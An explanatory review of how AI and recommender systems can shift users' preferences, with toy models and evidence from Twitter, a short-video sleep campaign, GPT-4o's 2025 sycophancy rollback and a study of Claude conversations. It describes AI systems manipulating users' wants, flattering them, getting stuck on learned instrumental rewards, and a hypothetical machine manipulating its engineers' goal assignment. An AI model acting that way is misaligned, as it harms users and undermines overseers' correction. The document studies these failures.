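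A defender of adding up wants moment by moment might say that, if the numbers are right, converting Bob makes him better off overall. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding the scores requires assuming a common scale for the two Bobs, which is contested. The natural Bob could also adjust his score to get his way. Scoring the conversion at −1,000 would protect him over three steps but not over twenty, when the later gains total 1,900. He would have to raise the penalty as the system planned further ahead, and the other Bob could respond by raising his own scores.

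These ways of scoring roughly match training methods in use, although Carroll and colleagues say that the matches depend on simplifying assumptions.

| Training method | Closest way of scoring |
|---|---|
| A recommendation system maximises clicks over many visits | What the user wants at each moment |
| Engineers learn one reward model, then train a chatbot on long conversations with it | What the user wanted at the start |
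| Raters judge a chatbot's reply after reading it | What the rater wants at the end |

A rater reads the reply before judging it, so training may favour replies that sway her by flattering her, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Such training often optimises each reply on its own, so Carroll and colleagues also compare it to serving present wants one step at a time.

### Looking less far ahead

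A system that considered only the next step would leave the natural Bob alone, since 10 is more than −100. This gives some support to Christiano's narrow approach, but a system that plans one step ahead can still cause other kinds of harm. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a user enjoys clickbait more than ordinary news today but trusts the service less tomorrow. The system chooses the clickbait if it looks one step ahead, but the news if it looks further. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this problem. However, no planning distance is safe in every case, because a system that plans far enough ahead to account for the lost trust also plans far enough ahead to gain from converting Bob.

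Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring and found a fault in each. One scores actions by the wants people would have had without the system. This allows for natural growth, but the system still makes Derek a poet. Another permits a plan only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. This protects Bob but also stops the trainer from ever nudging Diana. It also isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing. When an episode ends, for example, the service must start the next one or stop.

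All these examples give the system perfect knowledge of what each version of the person wants and how one version turns into another. They show that a designer who had learned all these wants perfectly would still have to decide which should count. The examples are tiny and their numbers are invented, so they can't show how often real systems face the kinds of choices modeled here.

### Impulsive and deliberate selves

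Bob's wants change from one step to the next, but a person can also want opposite things at once. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as having an impulsive self and a deliberate self. In this model, a user can engage more but benefit less.

A simplified, invented version with the viewer shows how this can happen. Her deliberate self decides whether to open the service in the evening. After each episode, her impulsive self starts another with probability *p*, so she watches *p*/(1 − *p*) more episodes on average after the first. Her deliberate self values the first episode at 3 and each later one at *v*, and every episode costs 1 in lost rest. Her average benefit for the evening is

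$$2+(v-1)\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Series | Chance that she plays another | Value of each later episode | Episodes per evening | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| More gripping | 75% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| More gripping and better | 75% | 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

If the service replaces the ordinary series with one that is more gripping but no better, her viewing doubles and her benefit falls by two-thirds. If the new series is also better, her viewing doubles and her benefit more than doubles. The viewing log shows four episodes in both cases, so even a service designed only to benefit her couldn't tell from the log whether it had.

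The service could learn more from other decisions. If the chance of another episode rose to 90%, she would watch ten a night, and at the lower value her benefit would be −2.5. Her deliberate self would then stop opening the service. People are also probably calmer when they decide to cancel a subscription than when they decide whether to watch another episode. The service could therefore learn something about her deliberate self from choices alone, if it gave more weight to the ones she makes in advance. But it would have to assume that the calmer choices are the better guide, and she would cancel only after the harm had occurred.

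### Treating means as ends

Much of what people want at any moment is a means to something else. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of a chess player who protects her queen only because it helps her win. A machine that learned from her moves might infer that she values the queen for its own sake.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out in a three-state problem that the lecture notes also use. In the *common state*, the reward is 0. From there, the system has a small chance ε per step of reaching the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move to the *terminal goal*, where the reward is a large amount *M*, and then it returns to the common state.

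To make this concrete, suppose a gardener is waiting for a rare seed, which arrives with a probability of 2% each day. When it comes, her robot spends a day digging, which she dislikes because of the mess. The next day the flower blooms, which is worth 20 to her, and then the waiting starts again. The robot can also put off planting and go on digging for ever. The best plan is to dig once and plant, which earns her an average daily reward of

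$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}=\frac{0.02\times 19}{1.04}\approx 0.37$$

Digging for ever earns −1 a day, the worst result possible.

The *value* of a state is how good it is to be there, counting what follows. A day of digging is unpleasant, but the flower is only a day away, so the value of digging is nearly as high as the flower's. Suppose the robot learns a reward function that is nine parts true reward and one part value.

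| State | True reward | Value, compared with waiting | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digging | −1 | 18.3 | 0.9 |
| Flower | 20 | 19.6 | 20.0 |

The robot digs for ever, even though the learned rewards score the flower about twenty times as high as digging. Planting the seed sends the robot back to a long wait, so under the learned rewards planting earns about 0.4 a day, while digging for ever earns 0.9. Here, a share of about 7% value is enough to cause the failure. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share, however small, the system will get stuck at the instrumental goal if the prize is large enough and the chances to pursue it are rare enough.

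Ordinary methods of learning from choices can produce such a mixture. A person compares two short clips of a system at work and picks the better one. The standard method assumes that she adds up the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues think she also considers where the clip leaves her, so that her score for a clip is closer to

$$r(s_0)+r(s_1)+\dots+r(s_{T-1})+V(s_T)$$

where *V* is the value of the last state. The gardener would prefer a clip that ends with the robot digging to one that ends with it standing about, although she dislikes digging. If every clip is a single step, the standard method learns her values and mistakes them for her rewards. With longer clips it learns a blend.

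A similar failure occurred in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, a system trained on learned rewards climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that had learned to value the short exercises might repeat them forever, because a cured patient would leave and provide no more reward.

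These results bear on Christiano's suggestion that a narrow learner could usefully pursue instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, without knowing what they are for. A machine that treated resources as an end might never let anyone spend them. However, this failure requires both a wrong reward and a long plan. If the gardener's robot looked only one day ahead, it would plant the seed, because the flower scores higher than another day of digging. Present choices would then be a good guide to the next step, but not to a plan of a thousand steps.

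Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the problem with three states, and they expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too strict for real systems. They think the danger is greatest when people can rarely reach what they want but can easily repeat a step towards it. Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 that a system could instead use the formula above to learn rewards and values separately from the same choices, though they doubt that any method will separate the two perfectly.

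### Judging with simulated hindsight

In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed hindsight feedback, in which raters see a simulation of an answer's consequences before they judge it. This might help raters give better guidance. For the streaming service, a rater would look at a closing screen and then at a simulation of the next morning before scoring the screen.

This differs from scoring by what a person wants at the end, because the rater learns about the consequences without living through them, so the system's action hasn't yet changed her. Bob, in his natural state, could watch a simulation of himself as a conspiracy theorist and reject it. Hindsight feedback comes closer to what Gabriel calls informed preferences than to future wants. It has the same problem with Diana, who might watch her energised self and still want to stay on the couch.

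The ratings also depend on the simulator's accuracy. Suppose autoplay leaves the viewer tired on 80% of mornings, and a rater gives the screen −1 if the simulation shows her tired and +1 if rested. An accurate simulator would produce an average rating of −0.6. One that showed her tired only 40% of the time would produce +0.2, and training would then favour autoplay. More raters wouldn't correct this, because they would all see the same inaccurate simulation.

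Someone also has to decide when the simulation stops, a problem Großmann raises for any standard based on consequences. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time might reasonably have thought the system was doing what they intended. If Transformers later caused severe harm, the same system would look misaligned in hindsight. Großmann wants designers to fix the target in advance and judge a system by what people could have known then. Simulated hindsight partly meets this demand, because the rater uses only predictions available before anyone acts. But Charlie's chatbot kept encouraging his unhealthy thoughts because its target was fixed in advance.

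### Weighing present and future selves

Instead of choosing one version of a person, a designer could take an average. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed this in 2019 for people facing choices that will change what they value. Simon Goldstein, another philosopher, explains the rule in a draft about corrigible machines. If *U* is how good an outcome is according to one self and α is the weight given to that self, the person should maximise the expected value of

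$$U_G=\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$$

Goldstein applies the rule to a machine that has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 by its present goal. If it keeps that goal, it will make 500 more, for a total of 1,000. If it lets its engineers give it a new goal, it will make 500 staples, each worth 10 by the new goal. This outcome is worth 500 by the present goal and 5,000 by the new goal, so the average with equal weights is 2,750. The machine therefore accepts the change, whereas a machine that served only its present goal would resist it.

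By the same sum, the machine gains whenever its goals become easier to satisfy, so the rule gives it a reason to manipulate its engineers into scoring each paperclip at 10. Pettigrew worries that equal weights would create a similar problem for people, because someone using them would often have to choose whichever career would best shape her values to fit it.

His answer is to give less weight to selves whose values are further from the present ones. In Bob's case, leaving him alone for three steps scores 30. With equal weights, converting him scores 0, the average of −300 for the present Bob and 300 for the converted Bob, so the system leaves him alone. But if the converted Bob were keener and scored each step at 150, the average would be 75 and the system would convert him. Cutting the converted Bob's weight from a half to a quarter lowers the score to −112.5, and the system leaves him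 alone again.

Diana's numbers are the same, so the lower weight also keeps her on the couch. A measure of distance between values can't distinguish someone who would join a cult from someone who would leave one, because the distance is the same in both directions. The rule also assumes that all the selves score outcomes on a common scale, which Carroll and colleagues question. Applying the rule requires more knowledge than serving either present or future wants alone, because the system must first learn what each possible future self would want.

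### Governing how wants change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that designers regulate how AI systems influence the development of people's wants, instead of aiming at what people want at any one moment. They distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. All four change, and people form them partly through what they do and the tools they use. For example, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

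Kanwal and Tran want changes in people's values to meet five conditions. The values should remain coherent, and people should endorse them on reflection. The changes should rest on sound knowledge, stay within limits that prevent manipulation, and leave people more capable when the future is uncertain. Kanwal and Tran note that many institutions already deliberately shape what people want, as public health campaigns do with smoking.

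Endorsement alone is not enough, because a person may endorse whichever habits she ends up with. Suppose one service stops at 11 pm every night for a month and another plays until 2 am. The viewer might endorse her habits after either month. The condition about knowledge could help distinguish the two if, after reading about the effects of short sleep, she still approved of the early nights but not the late ones. The conditions can also conflict. A woman who leaves the religion she grew up in may endorse the change even though it makes her values much less coherent.

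Measuring the changes is also a problem, because asking people about their preferences helps form those preferences. If a service asked the viewer every morning whether she was glad about the night before, the question might make her care more about sleep. The service would then have to decide whether that change met the conditions too.

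## Evidence from recommendation feeds and chatbots in use

Companies rely mainly on what people do within seconds of seeing something, and few learn much from asking people the next day how they feel about a choice. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) explains why, drawing on a workshop of 18 people from industry and research, with seven large platforms represented.

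### Why companies rely on clicks and ratings

Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted *engagement*, meaning how likely a user is to click, like, comment or keep watching. The core of the ranking score is usually a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,P(\text{user takes action }k)$$

Everything a user scrolls past produces data for this formula. Surveys produce far less, because a platform shows them to only a small fraction of users. Five of the seven platforms still used surveys, training models on the answers to predict how other users would respond. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in answers. Users can also press buttons such as "see less like this", but on most platforms no more than a few percent ever do.

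Benefit is harder still to measure. Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to keep it. Changes in ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about a major change to its ranking, it found no difference in well-being. Feeds could still harm some people, since a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few. If someone feels worse at the end of a month, nobody can say which of the thousands of posts she saw was responsible.

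Even the effect of a ranking change on a company's own interests can take months to show up in the data. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the opposite, removing several measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. In both cases, a two-week test would have favored the ranking that led to less use in the long run. Even the later results measure only how much people used the platforms, not whether they benefited.

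### What Twitter showed people and what they asked for

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking with its users' opinions of it. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

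Overall, people liked the tweets that Twitter picked only slightly better than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the political tweets it picked less than the most recent political tweets, by 0.18. The tweets Twitter picked expressed more anger than the recent ones (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Yet Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed. A model in which people have an impulsive and a deliberate self would predict this pattern.

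Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from people's answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. A Democrat would have seen fewer Republicans insulting Democrats, but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. Milli and colleagues could avoid much of this by breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, but they based that rule on their own idea of a good feed rather than on users' answers.

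The audit is good evidence about which tweets Twitter was selecting at the time, for a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It is weaker evidence about the alternative, because nobody used the third feed and half of the tweets available for it were Twitter's own picks. The survey measured what people wanted to be shown, which is a present want expressed with a little thought. It didn't cover whether the tweets were good for them or whether they would be glad in a month to have read them. The gap is therefore between two measures of present wants, clicks and survey answers.

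Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied people's broader values on the same platform, by then renamed X, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recruited 715 American users in autumn 2024 and compared how each ranked 19 values, such as tradition and caring, with the values a language model detected in posts. Posts from accounts people followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with their own values. The values that X's ranking favoured among those posts had a correlation of −0.15, which means the ranking tended to favour values that users ranked lower. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slight match for Republicans (0.04).

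Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain part of this. For each of three kinds of response, they calculated how well the values in posts matched a person's own values.

| Response to a post | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, though people often reply to a post because they disagree with it. In an invented example, a woman has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. With the 27-fold weight, it scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.001, or 0.127. She has a 2% chance of liking another post, which annoys her, and a 1% chance of replying to it. That post scores 0.29 and goes to the top of her feed. If replies and likes had equal weight, the scores would be 0.101 and 0.03, and the order would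 reverse.

Some of what people do in the moment agrees fairly well with what they say they value, and a platform can choose to give those actions more weight. The evidence about replies is thin, however, because the engagement data came from only 961 actions by 149 people, and replies were under 7% of engagement. Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether arguing with posts causes X to show people more of them.

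### Feeds that people design for themselves or others

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examines how young adults think about this gap. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but didn't engage with them any more.

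Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who gave low-quality news at most one coin when allocating their ideal feed and then engaged with it. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 met this condition, although a one-minute exercise is a weak guide to people's usual habits. The final sample was 20 people aged 19 to 24. One recalled liking a single conspiracy theory post and then getting a flood of similar ones.

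In the interviews, each participant chose a fictional person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and arranged a feed for that person from 15 posts. These feeds had less in common with a feed ranked by popularity than random selections did, and they put more reliable sources near the top. Their mix of political views was about as wide as the popular feed's, whereas Milli and colleagues got one-sided feeds from people's answers about single tweets.

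The tasks may account for this difference. Kim and colleagues gave people a politically balanced set of posts and asked them to design a feed for somebody else, based on values. A person can want to see fewer posts by her opponents and still believe that a good feed should include them. A machine would then learn what she wants now from her answers about individual posts, and something closer to what she believes is good for people from the feed she designs. The study had only 20 participants, selected for having a gap, so it can show how people reason about feeds but not how most people would use one they had designed.

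People also have to remember to tell a system what they want. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension of the same name that asks them while they scroll. For ten days, 15 people watched YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, on a computer. All of them could write down what they wanted more of, such as Beatles history, or less of, such as AI-generated videos. For eight people, the extension asked about these preferences during videos and adjusted the feed automatically. It adjusted the feed partly by simulating clicks and viewing, so that YouTube's ranking would respond as if the person had watched what she said she wanted. The other seven had to open a separate page to change their preferences and start the adjustment themselves.

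The people with Compass refined their preferences 11.5 times on average. The other group made one refinement in total, and one member forgot the tool existed. People watched the videos they had asked for when the feed offered them. These videos made up 49% of the feed and 59% of viewing time with Compass, compared with 20% and 21% without it.

Barua and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups for videos people wanted to avoid. That result bears more directly on the viewer who can't stop at one episode, because she watches videos she wishes she hadn't. The participants also wrote mostly about topics and seldom about how long or how compulsively they watched. Barua and colleagues call their findings suggestive because the groups were tiny and came from a university. Compass also differed from the other version in several ways, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement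 came from asking people questions.

### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

One field experiment tried to help people with almost exactly the viewer's problem. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, it raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 am:

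$$\text{score}=f(\text{user},\text{video},\text{context})+b$$

The bonus *b* applied only to the reminders, and only until a user had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the group with the bonus to 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the group with the bonus spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 am, and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

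The effect on people who saw a reminder because of the bonus must have been much larger than the average for the whole group, which includes many people who never received one. The bonus raised the share of people who received a reminder from about 2% to 18%. Allowing for this, Luo and colleagues estimate that a reminder increased late-night use by 93%.

They think the platform's software learned from the campaign. It had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. When those people watched a reminder, the software picked up evidence that they liked celebrities and started recommending related entertainment. In the weeks after the campaign, categories that celebrity fans tended to watch, such as games and anime, took up a larger share of people's feeds. Use of live broadcasts, which the software didn't select, stayed the same.

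Because assignment was random and the sample was large, the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased viewing. The explanation is less certain, because Luo and colleagues used changes in the software's recommendations to infer what it had learned. Celebrity videos made up 2.03% of recommendations in the comparison group and only about 0.03 percentage points more in the other group during the campaign, which seems a very small change to have caused such a large rise in late-night viewing. Luo and colleagues suggest that the software also became better at choosing videos within each category. They can't rule out that the reminders worked partly as advertisements.

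If the explanation is right, the campaign failed because its designers wanted people to sleep, but the software still ranked videos by predicted engagement, so it used each response to a reminder to predict what would keep that person watching. Luo and colleagues didn't measure sleep, regret or well-being, so the experiment shows that the campaign missed its goal but not how much harm it did.

### Thumbs-up ratings and flattery

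Chatbot developers also get immediate signals, including users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of replies. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, behaviour known as *sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

In an account published that May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies.

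An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 8 and a flattering one at 6, while predicted thumbs-up ratings score them at 4 and 9. If the ratings have a weight of 20%, the honest reply wins:

$$0.8\times 8+0.2\times 4=7.2 \qquad 0.8\times 6+0.2\times 9=6.6$$

At a weight of 40%, the honest reply scores 6.4 and the flattering one 7.2, so training favours flattery. It starts to do so once the weight passes about 29%, and an engineer could not tell from the ratings alone that this had happened.

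OpenAI's tests before the release didn't prevent the failure. A trial with a small number of users went well, as you would expect if the problem was that people liked the replies. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and none of the tests it used to make that decision were specifically for sycophancy. This account is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own mistake. The company didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

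### Ratings and regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar conflict in ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers, several of whom worked at Anthropic, used privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million conversations for signs of *disempowerment*. They define a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really hers, or act in ways that don't fit her values.

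In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate belief that people were persecuting them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and advised the user what to do about the relationship. Some users asked for romantic messages 50 to 100 times in a conversation. Claude gave them exact wording and instructions, such as waiting three hours before replying, and they seemed to send the messages as written.

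Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in this sample. These figures measure the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what users did afterwards.

Sharma and colleagues then examined conversations that users had rated, and found that those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, but developers collect their ratings, so training a model to earn thumbs-up ratings would risk encouraging these conversations.

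Some users also came to regret sending messages that Claude had drafted, and returned to say that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. These remarks are direct evidence that what people want now can conflict with their later judgement, and a rating given at the time could not capture them. But the researchers could see regret only when someone came back and expressed it in the same conversation. They give examples but no rate, and they don't show that the people who regretted a message were the ones who had rated the conversation highly. Sharma and colleagues accept that the higher ratings might also reflect a settled wish to let someone else decide, and they don't regard deferring to another's judgement as harmful in itself.

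With hindsight feedback, raters might have marked some of these conversations down, if a simulator could predict how a partner would react to a scripted message and how the user would feel about it a week later.

### Wanting a companion and liking one

People can feel drawn to something they don't much enjoy, as smokers often report. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested whether this happens with companion-like chatbots in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In their randomised trial, 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

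The researchers controlled how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to this behaviour and added it in different amounts, set by a number λ. The model sought a relationship most strongly at λ = 1, behaved as usual at 0, and kept the greatest distance at −1. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional or political topics, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

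The trial distinguished wanting to use the AI from liking it. A chatbot company that counts how often people return learns about how much they want to use it. If wanting and liking diverge, the company could get better at predicting who will open the app tomorrow without learning who will enjoy it. Wanting to open the app is a present want, while liking it is closer to the experience on which a user might later judge her choice.

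Because the trial assigned participants at random, it is much better evidence of the effects of companion-like behaviour than a survey of existing users, who may have chosen such chatbots because they were already lonely. But researchers set the schedule for talking to the model, and someone who picks her own companion and talks to it for two hours every night might react differently. Four weeks is also too short to show what happens to friendships over years.

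### What developers say they aim for

Developers now publish goals for their chatbots that go well beyond winning a user's immediate approval. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how the company wants Claude to behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from her final goals. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention any others it notices. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect her right to make decisions about her own life, and give weight to her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests.

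It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. A user who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can simply write it. But if she has said that she wants to improve her skills, writing the code for her might serve her badly.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells its models to help users without flattering them. Its 2025 versions say that if a conversation seems to be heading away from a user's longer-term goals, the model should briefly point this out, then respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. An October 2025 revision added a section telling models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

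Under both documents, an assistant should therefore consider what a person will want later and what is good for her, but when these conflict with what she wants now, it should usually do what she wants now. If the viewer told either company's assistant at dinner that she meant to stop watching at 11 pm, it could remind her at 11. If she still asked for another recommendation, under either document it would generally give her one.

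Little is known about whether training achieves these aims. The closest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user. The test used artificial prompts, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real training.

Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around that time, but the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. The data end before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't show whether it helped. A developer could test this by randomly assigning users to models trained with and without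 attention to long-term well-being, then asking them months later about specific advice they had followed.

### The objection from paternalism

A system that tries to serve what people will want later, or what is good for them, may end up overriding what they want now. *Paternalism* means interfering with someone's choices for her own good, and many people object to it even when the interference would help. An adult is entitled to watch another episode at 11 pm even if it leaves her tired the next day. An assistant that secretly gave her duller recommendations to get her to go to bed would be manipulating her, even if it accurately predicted how she would feel in the morning.

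Sharma and colleagues share this concern, although they study the harm that agreeable replies can do. They think people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI system that substitutes its judgement for the user's risks disempowering the user, even when the aim is to help. By their definition, a chatbot that talked the viewer into a healthier life for reasons she didn't hold would have harmed her in one of the ways they measured.

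Measures of what is good for a person can also be wrong. The Chinese platform's campaign treated use between 1 and 5 am as unhealthy. For a nurse who finishes her shift at midnight and sleeps until ten, an hour of videos at 2 am may be like an ordinary evening's viewing. The platform could have looked at when each person usually slept, but it would still have been guessing what was good for them from their behaviour.

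Surveys avoid some of that guesswork but introduce other problems. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people give noticeably different answers when asked whether they like a post and whether it is "good for the world". A company can also try different wordings until one gives the result it wants. According to former employees, Facebook chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Facebook may have been right to show less misinformation, but answers to a question chosen this way are poor evidence that users had asked for that.

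Defenders of longer-term targets can reply that ranking by engagement also overrides people's wishes. In Milli and colleagues' audit, users said they didn't want many of the political tweets that Twitter chose for them. The paternalism objection is also weaker when people set up the help themselves. If a Compass user writes that she wants fewer video game clips and the extension removes some, it is following her instruction, even if she would have watched them.

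Most people never write such instructions, so a company's default settings decide for them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about a feature that hides the number of likes on posts. When people had to turn the feature on, 0.72% did so, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Neither figure reliably measures how many people want their like counts hidden, but Meta still had to choose a default.
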